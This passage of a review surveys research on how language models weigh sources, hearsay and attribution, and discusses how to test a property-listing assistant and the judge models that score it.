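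Each model estimated the probability of the conclusion before and after the extra sentence, in separate conversations. That sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". With the first wording, every configuration's estimate moved in the expected direction, by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points on average. With the second, 13 of the 15 moved less, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, where the difference was too small to establish, and Qwen3.5-4B, whose estimate moved slightly more.

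The table shows five of the configurations. The last two columns give the share of sentences after which the estimate moved the wrong way.

| Model | Movement after "you learned" | Reduction after "someone said" | Wrong way, "you learned" | Wrong way, "someone said" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 points | 4.1 | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 9.2% | 11.7% |
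| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 16.3% | 22.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 16.3% | 19.2% |

Some of these reversals were large. In one scene with two college football players, a Gemma model put the probability of the conclusion at 80 per cent. Its estimate fell to 0 when the prompt stated that the players were ten years old, but rose to 100 when the prompt stated that "someone said" they were. The model seems to have treated an implausible rumour as evidence for the opposite.

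Jhang concludes that reporting changes the direction of movement and doesn't merely shrink it. I am less sure this holds in general. Estimates vary between calls, by an average of 2.3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9.6 for a small Qwen model. When the true movement is smaller, this random variation will push more estimates past zero. It can't explain a swing like the football one, but it could explain part of the rise in the table.

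The study can't show whether a reduction of 5 points is too little or too much. Its data record only the direction in which each sentence should move the estimate, and nobody asked people for their own probabilities under the two wordings. The right reduction also depends on how reliable "someone" is, which the prompt doesn't say. Suppose a conclusion is 80 per cent likely if the extra sentence is true and 40 per cent likely if it is false. A reader who trusts the speaker to be right 90 per cent of the time should arrive at 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76 per cent, a reduction of 4 points. A reader who trusts the speaker only 60 per cent of the time should arrive at 64 per cent, a reduction of 16 points.

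Jhang also tried only one wording for each condition. A named seller with money at stake might have a quite different effect from an anonymous "someone".

### Popular sites and reliable sites

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, used real news sites whose reliability other researchers had already rated. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Angola in 1984. Then they told each model that one of the sites gave a different figure, often a false one, and asked again. The 132 sites varied separately in popularity and reliability, so the researchers could measure the effect of each.

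Neither a site's popularity nor its reliability had much effect on how far the models moved. The correlation was 0.07 for popularity and 0.03 for reliability, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the question and the degree of error were the same, a model moved further for the more reliable of two sites in 51 or 52 per cent of comparisons, against the 50 per cent expected by chance.

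Newer and larger models were better at keeping a correct answer. When given a false figure, GPT-5 kept its correct answer 92 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for GPT-3.5. But the newer and larger models were no better at favouring reliable sites.

One objection is that a model already confident in its answer has no reason to change it, whatever the source, which would weaken the correlation even if the model judged its sources well. Another is that "the site said" sounds like hearsay from the user. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the second objection with two models by telling them that a web search had confirmed what the site said or by presenting the figure as a search result. The results were similar.

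When assessing claims about a flat, an assistant risks trusting a famous property portal that carries the seller's text at least as much as an obscure public register.

### Misjudging a source and failing to use the judgement

A model may ignore a source's reliability because it misjudges the source, or because it judges the source correctly but doesn't use that judgement in its answer. To distinguish these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to rate each site before answering again. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the reference ratings, so they misjudged many sites. How far they changed their answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, so they also only partly used their judgements. Asking for a rating first helped, but the correlation between the change in answers and the reference ratings was still only 0.09.

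The second failure is easier to see when the prompt gives the source's record. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 scenarios and tested 13 models, including several newer ones. In one part of the test, two sources disagreed, and one had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. They asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which report it supported. Then they swapped the records and changed nothing else.

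| Model | Named the better source | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |

All six models almost always identified the better source. GPT-6 Sol always followed the record, while Qwen3.8-27B never changed its choice. The records had little effect on GPT-5.4's choices, but giving a second report its own origin, rather than one shared with the first, changed them by 75 points.

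These results are more encouraging about new models than those of Ashkinaze and colleagues, but the tasks differ. Their task required models to remember how reliable a news site is, whereas here the models were given the record.

Changes to the prompt partly helped the models that failed. Restating the records and other facts about the evidence at the end of the prompt raised the effect of the swap from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B. Formatting the same facts as a structured record did not increase the effect further, but adding a written rule on how to weigh the evidence raised it by another 39 points. This fits the LaunderBench finding that models do better when given a conclusion about the sources than when they must draw it from the facts.

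For each claim, a tester should therefore ask the assistant where the figure came from and, in a separate conversation, how it would describe the flat. If it fails the first question, it needs better provenance records. If it fails only the second, better records alone probably won't help.

### When the only source is a bad one

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found a similar gap in *The SMeL Test*, which tested whether models ignore sources that no careful reader would trust. They invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, then had a model write documents about them in the style of sources such as an encyclopedia, a newspaper, a discussion forum and a fan-fiction site. Each document had a web address or other label showing its supposed source.

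In the simplest task, each model received one untrustworthy document among 15 irrelevant ones and a question that only the untrustworthy document answered. It was told to ignore unreliable sources and to reply "I don't know" if nothing better was available. Every model gave the untrustworthy document's answer more than 35 per cent of the time, and most did so nearly always. The models did far better when a reliable document gave a different answer. They could also say which sources were more reliable when asked directly.

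These models are from 2025, and the ones that reasoned before answering did best, so current assistants may well score higher. The pattern is still a concern for property because the seller is often the only source on wiring or noise. A test that always pairs the seller with an assessor would miss this harder case. Unlike fan fiction, a seller's claim belongs in a factual answer, as long as the assistant attributes it.

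### What native speakers do

Turkish provides a human benchmark because its verb endings let speakers show how strongly they commit to a claim. In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) asked 75 native speakers to supply the missing final verb in sentences. Some sentences began "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." and others "According to the lady next door, the water ...".

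When speakers used one of the two past-tense endings, they chose *-di*, which is linked to direct evidence or firm commitment, 67.7 per cent of the time for trusted sources and 51.8 per cent for doubtful ones. Nobody had witnessed anything in either case, which fits Aikhenvald's view that *-di* is often a neutral past.

Ten language models then completed a larger set of such sentences. Gemma 3 27B shifted in the same direction as the speakers, from 98.5 to 88.9 per cent. Orbita shifted the other way, from 67.5 to 81.5 per cent, and most of the rest showed no clear effect. Many answers were unusable because the model didn't supply a verb with either ending. Explicitly asking for the past tense fixed this for Gemma but not for every model. Most of the ten were fairly small, and several were built specially for Turkish, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest assistants.

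The human figures also give testers a realistic standard for models. People shift their use of endings by 16 points, but a tester who didn't know this might expect a complete switch and mark a model down for doing the same as people. Jhang's study lacks this kind of comparison.

### Nineteen ways to state one falsehood

The wording of an English sentence can also affect whether a model accepts a claim. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) took 3,462 false claims, such as "London is the capital of France", worded each in 19 ways, and checked whether 16 open-weight models with 30 billion parameters or fewer accepted them.

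Appeals to an authority, such as "according to the World Factbook", were more persuasive than average, while "my brother believes" and "might be" were less persuasive, roughly as they would be to a sensible reader. But commands beginning "Remember that" also worked well, as did speaking to the model as if to a small child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London"), though neither adds any evidence. A model that responds to "the surveyor measured" may therefore be reacting to an official tone rather than to the measurement. A tester could check this by including a version in which the seller writes like a surveyor.

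### What can mislead a tester

Many modern homes have ceilings about 2.4 metres high, so an assistant could give the right figure in the ceiling example without reading the material. A less common height, such as 2.73 metres, would make a lucky guess unlikely. Du and colleagues dealt with prior knowledge differently. They first checked that each model knew the true answer and dropped the facts it got wrong, so they could be confident that a change of answer came from the wording.

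If the tester invents the sources, the assistant has no prior knowledge of them either. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, made up a river village with two forecasters, one right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. On new forecasts, all six models gave the better forecaster more credence, by 15.5 to 41.1 points. Five of them also trusted that forecaster more about hidden natural causes of local events, but hardly more about spirits. A tester who invents a track record for a seller should therefore decide which subjects it covers, since being right about ten floor areas doesn't show that the seller knows anything about wiring.

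The judge model that scores the answers can make errors that penalise the behaviour under test. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing whether they were correct. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0 per cent of one set of correct answers in plain wording but only 47.8 per cent with the added doubt. Human judges were not affected. The larger Llama-3-70B fell only from 94.8 to 91.8 per cent, so a modern judge may be less affected.

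Labels can sway judges too. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that judges preferred answers labelled as human to those labelled as a model's, and preferred both to answers of unknown origin. An "expert" label had an even stronger effect. Access to the facts doesn't fully prevent this. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges with tools confirmed that a program had moved all 200 rows of a database, but the one that had also received a false warning from a supposed expert still failed the program.

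Giving the judge a narrow task is safer. It can identify whom the sentence names as the source and whether the sentence states the claim as fact, without being shown which version the assistant received. Ordinary code can then compare the judge's answers with that version. People should still check a sample, because even a small error rate distorts the result. A judge that wrongly flags 5 per cent of good answers would report about 11 promotion errors in 225 claims from an assistant that made none.

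Incidental wording in the prompt can matter more than the source. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, put 50 different phrases of certainty, doubt or attribution before the answers to trivia questions. GPT-3's accuracy on identical questions varied by up to 80 per cent. On questions about capital cities, its accuracy was 14 per cent with "We realize it's" and perfect with many other phrases. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, changing only the order of the reports also altered Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points. Testers therefore need to word each version of a test claim in several ways and present the documents in different orders. They also need to ask yes-or-no questions both ways round, as Du and colleagues did, because some models favour "no".

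Invented cases are also simpler than real listings. A test item usually has one claim with one obvious source, while a listing mixes measurements, opinions and copied text, often unlabelled. Ahdritz and Kleiman replaced their invented documents with pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a small contradiction, such as the colour of someone's shirt. The models generally did worse because style was a less useful clue: real articles from good and bad sites resemble each other more than an encyclopedia resembles fan fiction.

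A property test could reduce this problem by using real listings, clutter included, and changing only the source of one claim in each. The tester would still need to know the right label for every claim. Two people should label the claims independently, and the results should report the claims they disagree on separately, since an assistant can hardly be wrong about a label that careful readers dispute.
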